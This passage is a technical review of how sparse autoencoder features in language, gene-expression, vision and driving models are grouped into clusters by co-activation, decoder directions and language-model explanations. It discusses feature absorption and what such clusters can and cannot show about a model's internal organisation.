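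Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions had higher phi values than random pairs, and that the effect was stronger at layer 12 than at layer 0. Both layers process the same text, so the text alone doesn't explain the difference, and the model itself may contribute to it. But each layer has its own dictionary, and many features in early layers respond to a single token, so the difference could also come from what each dictionary learned. Li and colleagues write that they have not explained why the structure forms.

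Large groups can also exist without any clear pattern in the directions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each input is a cell, and each token stands for a gene. Kendiukhov trained an SAE for every layer, linked features that fired together on the same gene more often than in randomly permuted data, and used Leiden community detection to group the linked features into "modules". This produced 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12.

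The six modules at Geneformer's first layer correspond to broad cell functions, including cell division, metabolism and immune signalling. But the decoder directions were only 0.075 standard deviations more similar within modules than between them, and maps of the directions showed no visible groups.

The choice of window may partly explain the contrast with Gemma-2-2b. Features that fire on the same token together rebuild one activation, so two with nearly the same direction would be redundant, which the sparsity limit discourages. This doesn't apply to features that fire on different tokens in the same document. But the studies also differ in model, data and dictionary, so this explanation is a guess.

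Module membership is uninformative when modules are very large. Geneformer has only 6 to 12 modules per layer, and they cover at least 96% of the features, so an average module contains several hundred. Kendiukhov found that 95% to 98.5% of the features without a known biological annotation shared a module with annotated ones, but cautions that with so few modules this overlap "may be nearly unavoidable". It therefore may not be evidence that the unannotated features also have a biological meaning.

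### Small families in scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues looked for much smaller groups, or families, each with a general "parent" feature and several more specific "children". They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts into vectors, and trained separate feature dictionaries for the two subjects. They then used a maximum spanning tree to build families based on which features fired together. One astronomy family covers machine learning and includes features for deep learning, Gaussian processes and regression.

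GPT-4o wrote a short description of each family based on the labels of its features, then used the description to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The table below gives the results for three dictionary widths in each subject.

| Subject and width | Median family size | Correlation of predicted with actual activation | Parent-child ratio | Joint firing, inside vs outside families | Same, weighted by strength | Features in a clean family |
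|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 3,072 | 6 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 36% |
| Astronomy, 6,144 | 6 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 31% |
| Astronomy, 9,216 | 7 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 24% |
| Computer science, 3,072 | 5 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 23% |
| Computer science, 6,144 | 5 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 30% |
| Computer science, 9,216 | 7 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 41% |

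A family counts as clean if predictions from its description score at least 0.8 on both correlation with actual activation and F1. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of actual activations that were predicted. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a clean family. O'Neill and colleagues describe the low-scoring families as mostly spurious.

Even the clean families may not be typical of the dictionary, because they describe the features that are easiest to label. A feature could enter a family only if it met the same two thresholds with its own label. In computer science, the median correlation for single features was between 0.65 and 0.71, so this rule excluded more than half of the dictionary. The selection was also noisy, because each feature's score came from six abstracts, three that activated it and three that didn't.

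The family descriptions were also tested in a way that makes success easier. GPT-4o worked from a list of feature labels, and a capable language model can usually find a broad term for five or six topics in the same science. The positive test examples were abstracts that strongly activated the family's own children. A description broad enough to cover every child could therefore predict these abstracts well even if the children were barely related.

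The parent-child ratio, which is meant to test the hierarchy, divides how often children fire with their parent by how often they fire with one another. A high value suggests specific topics under a shared general one. But the procedure always makes the more common feature the parent, and this alone raises the ratio. If a parent applies to 10% of abstracts, each child applies to 1%, and all of them fire independently, a child will fire with the parent ten times as often as with any other child. The ratio will then be 10 without any hierarchy. The astronomy ratios of about 7 to 12 are therefore hard to interpret without the features' frequencies. The widest computer science dictionary, with a ratio of 1.22, shows little sign of a hierarchy, because its children fire with one another almost as often as with their parents.

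The comparison of joint firing inside and outside families also calls for caution, because the procedure built the families from joint firing, so a ratio above 1 is close to guaranteed. Weighting the ratio by activation strength gives a somewhat more independent check. The weighted ratio fell to 0.89 in the narrowest computer science dictionary, which means that features in different families were slightly more alike by this measure than features in the same family. The evidence for the astronomy families is more consistent, with weighted ratios from 3.05 to 5.87 across all widths.

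O'Neill and colleagues also looked for groups in the decoder directions and found none. In the families they plotted, many abstracts lay along straight lines, each line corresponding to a single active feature. None of these families formed a curved shape such as the weekday circle.

The astronomy and computer science dictionaries are based on the same embedding model, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the features depend on the text. Most astronomy features had no close counterpart in computer science. The machine-learning family was an exception because both subjects cover that topic. Its eight features had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 with their nearest computer science counterparts, and replacing their labels with those of the counterparts lowered the average correlation by only 0.07. A family can therefore partly reappear in a dictionary trained on different text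 if that text covers the same topic.

The same comparison found ten pairs of features with nearly identical directions but little overlap in meaning. One astronomy feature was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies", while its computer science counterpart was about subgraphs, which are parts of networks. The embedding model may represent something more general, such as parts within a larger whole, or just the shared prefix. Either way, an explainer given only one subject's abstracts would label the direction much more narrowly, and a family description based on such labels would also be too narrow.

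The study also used features to steer a literature search. For 50 real queries in each subject, O'Neill and colleagues set one active feature in the query's embedding to zero and strengthened an unrelated one. They then retrieved the ten closest papers. A language model compared the results before and after and picked which feature had changed from five options. Its accuracy was about 20% higher for these edits than for queries a language model had rewritten in words, when both were equally similar to the original query.

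O'Neill and colleagues repeated the test with whole families, changing all the features in a family by the same amount. Accuracy was similar to that for single features, but changing families beat rewriting only when the change weakened a topic. They suggest that weakening a topic works best when it affects all of the topic's variants, whereas strengthening it doesn't require every specific child feature.

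This makes families useful for search but is little evidence of how the embedding model is organised internally. The embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer could respond to the family as a unit. The search only compares the changed vector with the papers' vectors. The study's baseline was also a rewritten query rather than a random set of features of the same size, so the benefit may not depend on how the families were chosen.

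### Groups that fire on the same word

Abstract-level groups don't separate features that describe the same word from those that merely occur in the same text. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied features that fired together on single tokens in GPT2-Small and Gemma-2-2b. They calculated the Jaccard similarity for each pair of features and removed weak links until the largest group had at most 200 members. Most features were left on their own, but some formed groups small enough to inspect by hand.

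One group of features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A "hub" feature fires in every case, while "spoke" features distinguish phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Intermediate phrases activate a mixture of spokes. In "many of", the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, and in "almost all of" the order is reversed. The relative strengths of the spokes therefore follow a scale of quantity that no single feature represents.

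The exact form of this group depends on the dictionary. A similar group appeared in a sparser dictionary for the same layer, in which an average of 22 features fire per token instead of about 80, but there the categories of phrases mixed less. A related group appeared at layer 18. This recurrence makes it more likely that the model represents differences in quantity, but the degree of mixing could be a product of the SAE's sparsity.

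The weekday group in GPT2-Small shows how a group can reveal what a single feature's explanation would miss. At layer 0, seven features each respond to one day, and an eighth, the hub, fires alongside each of them when the day's name has no space before it. GPT-2's tokenizer treats "Monday" with and without a preceding space as different tokens, and the hub marks this difference. Looked at alone, the hub seems to be a second Tuesday feature, because it fires most strongly on that word.

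This also explains how features for different days could form one group even though they never fire on the same token. A detail of how the text is divided into tokens connects them, rather than a general concept of a weekday. Clarke and colleagues found other hubs that mark differences in word form, including British and American spellings ("-ise" and "-ize"), words ending in "-ist" and "-ism", and singular and plural names for citizens of a country.

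Some groups have missing members. The month group in GPT2-Small leaves out May, although the dictionary has a feature for it. A group for number words in Gemma-2-2b covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". To find out why, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates number words from other text. The feature closest to this direction responds most strongly to "one", but it seldom fires with the other number features, so the clustering method had no link to find.

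Clarke and colleagues suggest that the gap may be related to feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on some cases because a more specific feature covers them. If the "one" feature had absorbed the general number features in this way, the model could still represent "one" as a number. The incomplete group would then reflect how the SAE splits cases among its features rather than how the model organises them. Clarke and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from the SAE or the model.

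Other groups seem to follow ambiguity. In a wider dictionary for GPT2-Small, five features separate uses of "how": asking a question, describing a degree ("how difficult this is") and describing a manner ("how doctors can use it"). Several of them fire at once in phrases that are harder to classify. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the model's uncertainty about which meaning applies. But an SAE will often need two features to rebuild an activation that lies between their decoder directions, however later layers use it. Mixed firing shows that the activation is intermediate, which could have causes other than uncertainty.

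Clarke and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT2-Small with 768 to 49,152 features and found that the average group was smaller in wider dictionaries. Part of this trend may come from the method, which limits the largest group to 200 features. That limit is 26% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4% of the widest, so the wider dictionaries may need stricter thresholds, which break up more groups.

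Comparing joint firing with the rate expected by chance avoids this problem. Clarke and colleagues found that many pairs fired together less often than expected and some more often. Pairs that exceeded the expected rate became less common as width increased, so the trend isn't just a result of the group-size limit.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that features can fire together simply because the dictionary is too narrow to include a more specific feature. For example, a narrow dictionary might describe a red circle with one feature for "red" and one for "circle", while a wider one has room for a "red circle" feature. They accept that such groups may not reflect how the model combines concepts at all. If so, a group that disappears in a wider dictionary is better evidence about the dictionary's size than about the model.

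The examples also come from a selective search. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable cases among groups of five to seven features, in a search they describe as qualitative and non-exhaustive. These groups were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT2-Small, and the most active features on a group's tokens were more likely to lie outside the group. Clarke and colleagues show that such groups exist but do not estimate how common they are.

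### Groups that match known properties of the data

A group of features is easier to judge when we can compare it with something known. Gagvani and colleagues studied a self-driving model that plans a path for the next five seconds from a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). Their four groups of features come from the model's final block, just before it produces possible paths.

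Two groups were most active when the car was driving straight, one at low speed and one at high speed. The other two corresponded to left and right turns. Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active group and labelled each group with the most common route instruction among its scenes. The labels matched the actual instruction in 98.3% of scenes, although the clustering hadn't used the instructions.

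The overall accuracy of 98.3% makes the match look closer than it is, because most of the scenes involve driving straight. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. To produce that overall figure, straight driving must make up roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would also score 80% to 90%. The unweighted average of the three accuracies is 93%, still far above the 33% from always answering "straight".

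A more basic problem is that the route instruction is one of the model's inputs. The model combines it with the car's recent motion, including speed, to form the vector from which it later plans the path. The groups therefore recover information the model was given, not a concept it had to work out from the image. They do show that this information is still prominent after four blocks of processing.

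Gagvani and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to the variation in the features. They combined 9,000 images with all three instructions and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily. The instruction, the motion history and their interaction accounted for 67% of the variation. The image accounted for 14.3% on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. These figures cover all the features together, so they don't show how much the image contributes to any particular group.

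The threshold check also shows that purity is weak evidence for the two straight-driving groups. The single large component that forms at a threshold of 0.20 mixes different driving situations, but it had a perfect purity score because its 50 most active scenes all had the instruction "straight". Purity is stronger evidence for the turning groups, because turns are much rarer. At a threshold of 0.40, the left-turn group kept 27 of its 36 features and the right-turn group kept 23 of its 27.

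To find out whether features affect the planned path, Gagvani and colleagues added pedestrians or stop signs to images, or turned green lights red, and recorded which features changed. They then strengthened the same features directly, one at a time, and measured how much the planned braking changed. The direction of the change in braking matched the feature's response to the edited image in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so the response to the image explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. Since the experiment changed single features, it doesn't test whether any of the four groups acts as a unit.

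Features in gene-expression models can be compared with known biology. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they shared a known function, pathway or interaction more often than expected by chance. After correction for multiple tests, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's had at least one significant match. This test covered only single features. For modules, Kendiukhov relies on a map that arranges features by their biological annotations, and the map gives some support to the idea that features in the same module have related functions.

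Such matches don't require the model to understand much biology. Genes that work in the same pathway are often active in the same cells, so a model that learned only which genes are active together could produce similar modules. Learning which genes control others would be harder, because control has a direction. A transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off, can affect its targets without being affected by them.

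Kendiukhov tested this in Geneformer, using data from cells in which researchers had suppressed a single gene. The test covered 100 suppressed genes, 48 of which code for transcription factors. At least one feature responded in 92 cases, but the responding features matched the factor's known target genes for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

The first dictionaries used data from only one type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained new ones with immune, kidney and lung cells as well. The number of transcription factors that passed rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three passed again. Such unstable results look more like noise than a real improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the SAE's training data.

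This conclusion may be too strong, because other limitations could also hide regulatory information. The original dictionaries leave 15% to 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that portion could contain the missing information. The database of known targets is also incomplete, and an average of only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, which leaves little for the test to detect. Still, the result shows that features can match biological categories well without showing how genes control one another.

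Kendiukhov also removed single features from both models and measured the effect on their predictions. For 50 annotated features in Geneformer, the median effect on genes with the matching annotation was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. In scGPT, the ratio was 0.98, so there was no sign of a specific effect. Kendiukhov thinks this is at least partly because the scGPT experiment gave every gene the same expression level, as the original values were no longer available. Neither experiment removed a whole module.

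### Why joint firing can't establish a functional unit

Whether a feature fires at layer 12 depends only on the text, the model's layers up to that point and the SAE's encoder. If someone replaced all the later layers with random ones, the features would still fire on the same tokens and form the same groups. Even a perfect record of joint firing therefore can't show that the model uses a group as a unit.

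Researchers can still use observation to help separate the other possible sources of a group by changing one source at a time. Comparing dictionaries of different widths on the same text, as Clarke and colleagues did, can show which groups depend on the dictionary. Training dictionaries on different text with the same model, as O'Neill and colleagues did, can show which depend on the data. Neither comparison fully isolates one source, because a new dictionary may also differ through chance in its training. But a group that persists across both is a better candidate for part of the model's own organisation than one found in a single dictionary.

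## Case studies: clusters of suffix, prefix and topic features

When features are grouped because they fire together, the group is hard to check, since there is usually no independent list of the features that belong in it. Spelling is an exception because anyone can tell whether a word starts with S, so we know which words a family of first-letter features should cover. Topics have no such clear test, but in one small model we can trace how the surrounding words activate a topic neuron.

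### Word endings and word pieces

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their explanations, lists a feature at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-4o mini described as 'variations of the suffix "-en" in words'. It fires on about 0.007% of tokens. Neuronpedia also lists a feature for word endings at layer 6 of GPT2-Small, which GPT-4 Turbo described with the examples "ile", "ock", "le", "l", "IL" and "EL".

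These descriptions are weak evidence that either feature responds to suffixes. Five of GPT-4 Turbo's six examples contain the letter L, so the GPT2-Small feature might respond to that letter more than to word endings. Neuronpedia lists no score for the explanation. The examples also mix suffixes with other word endings. The "-en" in "wooden" turns a noun into an adjective, but the "ock" in "clock" has no meaning of its own.

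Such features are easier to understand as responses to tokens. A tokenizer like GPT-2's starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Frequent words become single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces. Because the merges depend on frequency rather than grammar, the same "en" token can occur both where it is a suffix and where it isn't.

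Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that common words often have four versions, because a capital letter changes a word's token just as a preceding space does. They studied individual neurons instead of SAE features and found many that fire on one particular word or word piece. They compared each of these neurons' responses when the letters formed a whole word, began a longer word or came in the middle of one. Near-duplicate neurons for the same letters sometimes responded differently to these cases. A similar comparison would show whether the Llama feature responds to "-en" as an ending or wherever those letters occur.

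Even a clear response to word endings would not show what the model does with them. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix gives a quick estimate of which next tokens the feature makes more likely. For the "-en" feature, Neuronpedia's top results include "iscard", "onomy" and "stein", which have no obvious connection with the ending or with one another. But this calculation skips the later layers, and a feature at layer 2 of a 32-layer model may have most of its effect through them.

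Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of calculation on GPT2-medium and found a neuron with a much clearer effect. It favours tokens that begin with a space, so it makes the model more likely to start a new word than to continue the current one. Word-piece features would be a useful input for this neuron, but the calculation doesn't show where its input comes from.

### Where each kind of feature occurs

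To find out which neurons are common to different models, Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random starting points. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy had close counterparts in the others. They sorted these neurons into families using several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token "yes" or "no", for example according to whether it contains a digit. The score for a neuron is

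1 − [(1 − β)σ²(v | no) + βσ²(v | yes)] / σ²(v)

where v is the neuron's activation, σ² is its variance and β is the share of tokens labelled "yes". A score of 1 means that the label accounts for all the variation in the neuron's activation.

These families can't be a product of an SAE, because neurons are part of the model itself. They also can't depend on one random starting point. They could still come from the training text, since all five copies learned from the same data.

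*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studied a different part of the model, attention, which moves information between tokens. Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads that do this separately. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' outputs and inspected the ten features most closely associated with each head.

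| Units | Kind | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT2-medium (Gurnee and colleagues) | One word or word piece | First two of 24 layers |
| | Previous token | Layers 4–6 |
| | Grammar, such as plurals and verb forms | No particular layers |
| Attention features in GPT-2 Small (Kissane and colleagues) | Single tokens and pairs of tokens | Layers 0–3 of 12 |
| | Related verbs, and concepts such as reasoning or time | Layers 4–9 |
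| | Grammatical adjustments and some token pairs | Last layer |

Both studies found that features for particular tokens are most common in early layers. This makes sense because the first layer receives one vector per token, and the model needs attention to combine the pieces of a word. The pattern has exceptions. If GPT-4 Turbo's description is roughly right, GPT2-Small has a word-piece feature at layer 6, and Kissane and colleagues found some features for wider context in layers 0 to 3.

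In both cases, people looked at the units first and then chose the categories. This is weaker evidence of a natural group than if a clustering method had found suffixes without being set up to look for them. The "-ist" and "-ism" features are closer to that stronger evidence, because Clarke and colleagues found them through joint firing alone.

### First-letter features and absorption

The most thorough test of a spelling family uses first letters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word to complete in the same way. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the new word to find a direction for each of the 26 letters. For each letter, they then chose the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

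None of the dictionaries matched the probes' accuracy. In very sparse dictionaries, the first-letter features seldom fired on words that began with a different letter, but they missed many that began with the right one. In less sparse dictionaries, they missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

For example, feature 6510 at layer 3 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

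Feature 1085 also supplies the missing information about the first letter. The cosine between its decoder direction and the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of that for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

To test whether the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time. They measured how much this changed the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. Removing feature 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. When they first took the probe's direction out of feature 1085, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

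This is feature absorption. The model represents the first letter of "short", but the dictionary has moved that information into a feature that seems to be about something else. Any word with its own feature could drop out of its letter's family in the same way, and Chanin and colleagues use "snake" as an example of a word that might have one. Absorption might also explain why "one" is missing from Clarke and colleagues' group of number words.

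Absorption happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose that s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is then s + t. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with the following weights, where δ measures the degree of absorption from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
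| "Starts with S" | s − δt | s |
| "Short" | t | t + δs |

On the word "short", the first feature, "starts with S", has strength (s − δt)·(s + t) = 1 − δ, and the second has strength 1. The SAE rebuilds the activation as (1 − δ)s + (t + δs), which equals s + t for any δ. The two strengths add to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire. On other S words, it still fires at full strength.

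This calculation allows the decoder vector t + δs to be longer than one. If the SAE keeps its decoder vectors at length one, the "short" feature has to fire at √2 (about 1.41) under full absorption. That is still less than the total activation of 2 without absorption, so the incentive for absorption remains.

Training produces the same result in practice. Chanin and colleagues created artificial activations from four known features and trained a four-feature SAE on them. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When a specific feature could fire only alongside a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

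Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They counted a case as absorption only if the probe identified the letter, none of the main features for that letter activated, and one other feature clearly had the largest effect on the answer. That feature's direction also had to have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

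The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, so adding more features can make a first-letter family less complete. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the count leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several features share the missing information. The test also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing features on the original word has little effect.

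### What absorption does to a cluster

Absorption can make all the main ways of grouping features miss a member of a family. The features for "starts with S" and "short" don't fire together on the word "short", so token-level co-activation wouldn't link them. Their explanations have little in common. Their directions may not be close either, since their cosines with the same probe are about 0.6 and 0.12, which would give a cosine of only about 0.07 between them if the probe direction were all they shared. Chanin and colleagues didn't test clustering, but their figures suggest that a first-letter cluster would often miss features that carry first-letter information.

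Some apparent gaps are easier to deal with, such as one dictionary's separate features for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This is ordinary feature splitting. Both features are easy to identify, so a cluster that includes them can still cover the letter.

A missed case can also mean that the rule used to judge the feature is too simple. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that fires when a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as "black" after "blackboard". The feature helps the model predict "board" next. In a million tokens, it missed 68 cases that fit this pattern. Kissane and colleagues checked each one and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because a stronger pattern in the text pointed to another token. The same explanation doesn't work for "short", which does start with S.

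The test also depends on how well a feature must perform to count as a family member. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first-letter task to measure absorption and splitting, and treats a feature as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. A feature that fires only on words starting with its letter can pass by firing on just over a quarter of them. A complete set of 26 such features could therefore miss most words.

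Evidence for first-letter families also comes from outside SAEs. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT2-medium that fire most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Such neurons recurred across the five copies of the model for 18 of the 26 letters. This makes it more likely that first letters are part of how language models organise tokens, though GPT2-medium and Gemma-2-2B may not represent them the same way.

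Chanin and colleagues also tested whether changing first-letter features changes the model's answer. They set the feature for a word's real first letter to zero and raised the feature for a random letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, this often worked well at layers 7 to 9, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption may explain some of the failures, because another feature could still supply the original letter.

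These experiments show that later layers use first-letter information when the model is prompted for it, but not whether the model uses it in ordinary text. Each edit changed only two letters' features, so the experiments don't test whether the 26 features work as a group.

### Topic features

Topic features can stay active throughout a passage, even on unrelated words such as "the". Kissane and colleagues describe features for text about pets, and Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires in medical abstracts but not in other kinds of text. The document-level groups that Li and colleagues found could contain such features, or just features for individual words that tend to occur in the same documents.

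Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows how the first layer of GPT2-Small can detect a topic. Each attention head computes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens. Six of the layer's 12 heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text, and their weights depend only weakly on which words it contains. Their combined input to neuron j is therefore close to a simple sum:

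p₁c(j, x₁) + p₂c(j, x₂) + … + pₙc(j, xₙ)

Here, xᵢ is the token at position i, pᵢ is a weight that depends on i, and c(j, xᵢ) is the amount this token adds to or subtracts from the neuron's input. Gibson calculated these amounts from the model's weights and a single "calibration text", which sets the scale for each head.

The approximation is fairly accurate. Gibson tested it on 1,000 random web texts, with "the" as the current token. For the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation between the estimated and actual input from the six heads was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 14%. It worked less well for a religion neuron on text from the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of common words such as "the".

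Gibson found hundreds of neurons that respond to context in this way, including ones for astronomy, religion and computer code. One responds to Commonwealth English. Words that increase its input include "colour", "Manchester", "BBC" and "NHS", while "color", "Texas", "baseball" and "GOP" reduce it. "Colour" and "Manchester" are both common in British texts, though their meanings are unrelated. Mentions of the NHS would therefore increase the neuron's input even in an article with American spelling.

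Tokenisation probably helps this neuron too. Fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas" increase its input, while whole words such as "recognize" and "recognized" reduce it. This is probably because GPT-2's tokeniser has a single token for "recognize" but splits "recognise" into "recogn" and "ise", so the fragment indicates British spelling before the model reaches the ending.

At this layer, the model tracks a subject mostly by adding up evidence from words that tend to appear in the same documents. Word order matters only through the position weights, which change slowly, so shuffling a passage should have little effect on the sum. Gibson found the Commonwealth neuron by examining the model's weights, and it never fired on the calibration text, so the topic isn't just a product of the researcher's text sample. The model had learned which words belong together and stored that information in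 a single neuron.

Topic features in later layers could depend on more than word counts. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output of attention is a weighted sum, so Kissane and colleagues can divide the strength of an attention feature among the earlier tokens that contribute to it. For a pets feature, this could show whether most of the strength comes from words such as "dog" and "vet". But by the middle layers, the activation on "dog" also contains information from other words, so a list of contributing tokens wouldn't show whether the feature responds to the subject or just to its vocabulary.

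Gibson's method is hard to extend to many newer models, which encode a token's position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads. It also explains only what goes into a neuron, not how later layers use the neuron's output. If a clustering method grouped features for "colour", "NHS" and "Manchester" in GPT2-Small, Gibson's results would be good evidence that the model itself combines these words. They would not show whether the model uses the combination to choose between "colour" and "color" later in the text, to predict British place names, or for something else.

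## Groups formed from explanations, and how far the explainer shapes them

Gibson used the model's weights to work out what the Commonwealth English neuron responds to, but most features have only a short description written by a language model. Researchers can cluster these descriptions without running the model again. The clusters have readable themes, such as vehicles or clothing, but a vague or inaccurate description can put a feature in the wrong cluster.

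### Maps for browsing a dictionary

Li, Wen and colleagues built ConceptViz to help people find features for a concept they already have in mind. It covers dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b and uses explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote for Neuronpedia. When a user types a concept such as "superhero", the system ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest explanations each one contains. It then shows the chosen layer's features on a map, which switches from 10 clusters to 30 and then 90 as the user zooms in.

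Each cluster's name comes from its most distinctive words. ConceptViz treats all the explanations in a cluster as one document and scores each word by

share of the cluster's words × log(number of clusters / number of clusters containing the word)

A word that occurs in every cluster scores zero, because log 1 = 0. Stock words such as "references" therefore tend to drop out of the cluster names, even though they were in the explanations that the system clustered. A shared phrase can help group features without appearing in the cluster's name.

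In one demonstration, a user found a feature described as "references to superhero characters and their narratives" in a cluster named "individuals". Three other features that fired on names such as Superman and Batman were in clusters named "technical", "medical" and "scientific". The user took these cluster names as a hint that the three features weren't really about superheroes. The user checked one such feature and found no common theme in the passages that activated it most strongly, though Ward linkage had still assigned it to a cluster.

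Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, mapped 8,192 features from the part of Gemma 3 that processes images. They explained each feature in three ways. In the usual method, a language model describes what the five images that activate the feature most strongly have in common. In the steering method, the researchers give the model a blank white image, add the feature's decoder direction to the activations, and ask the model what it sees. The third method adds the direction while the model processes the five images.

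The map uses the best-scoring of the three explanations for each feature, so it isn't based on steering alone. Ferrando and colleagues also removed features whose best explanation scored poorly, which left about 5,000 of the 7,690 that ever fired. They embedded the explanations and used k-means to form 30 clusters, including animals, trees and foliage, vehicles, and repeating patterns. Gemma 3 named each cluster from a random sample of 20 explanations.

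The filter removes about a third of the active features from the map, and a different score might remove different ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard interpretability metrics for vision SAEs don't correlate with one another. Even the same metric can select different features. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages from the same text, the ten highest-scoring features on three of their four metrics overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict.

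Both maps are useful for search. Ferrando and colleagues searched for explanations about depth and perspective, which earlier work had described as unique to another vision model, and found apparent examples in Gemma 3. In the ConceptViz study, 12 students with experience of language-model research gave the map an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for showing how features are distributed. A cluster can help with search even if many of its members don't belong, because users can inspect the features they find. But a cluster used as evidence of how the model is organised has to have the right members, and they shouldn't depend on which explainer was used.

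### How wording creates and hides clusters

Stock phrases in explanations can make different features look alike. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini described one feature as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and another as "Technical terms related to databases and software development", although their decoder directions are far apart. A more specific explainer described the first in terms of HTML and CSS, and the second in terms of code that sets up databases. Both features concern programming, but the shared opening makes them seem closer than the specific descriptions do.

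Differences in wording can also separate features that belong together. The same study includes two features with similar directions, one for "has" and one for "have". GPT-4o-mini described the first by its meaning, as "Phrases indicating possession or ownership", and the second by its form, as "Instances of the word 'have' in various forms and contexts". A clustering method could put the first with features about property and the second with features for individual words.

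One unit can have several descriptions that would each put it in a different cluster. Neuronpedia lists five for unit 958 at layer 6 of GPT2-Small, which appears to be one of the model's own neurons rather than an SAE feature. Users wrote four of them, including "part of", "A part or segment of a whole" and a longer one about prepositions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "phrases indicating someone being part of a group or organization". All five could describe much the same text, but they suggest clusters for fixed phrases, quantities, grammar and organisations.

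Explainers also write in different styles. For feature 91164 at layer 11 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia shows a one-word description by Gemini 2.0 Flash, "cluster". OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a full sentence about a "neuron" that responds to the word "Cluster", especially in headings or labels. Both are plausible, since the feature's decoder direction promotes various forms of "cluster" as the next token. But when the descriptions are embedded, the single word might be close to descriptions of star clusters or groups of computers, and the sentence closer to descriptions of document formatting. If each model explained half of a dictionary's features, style alone could put some related features in different groups.

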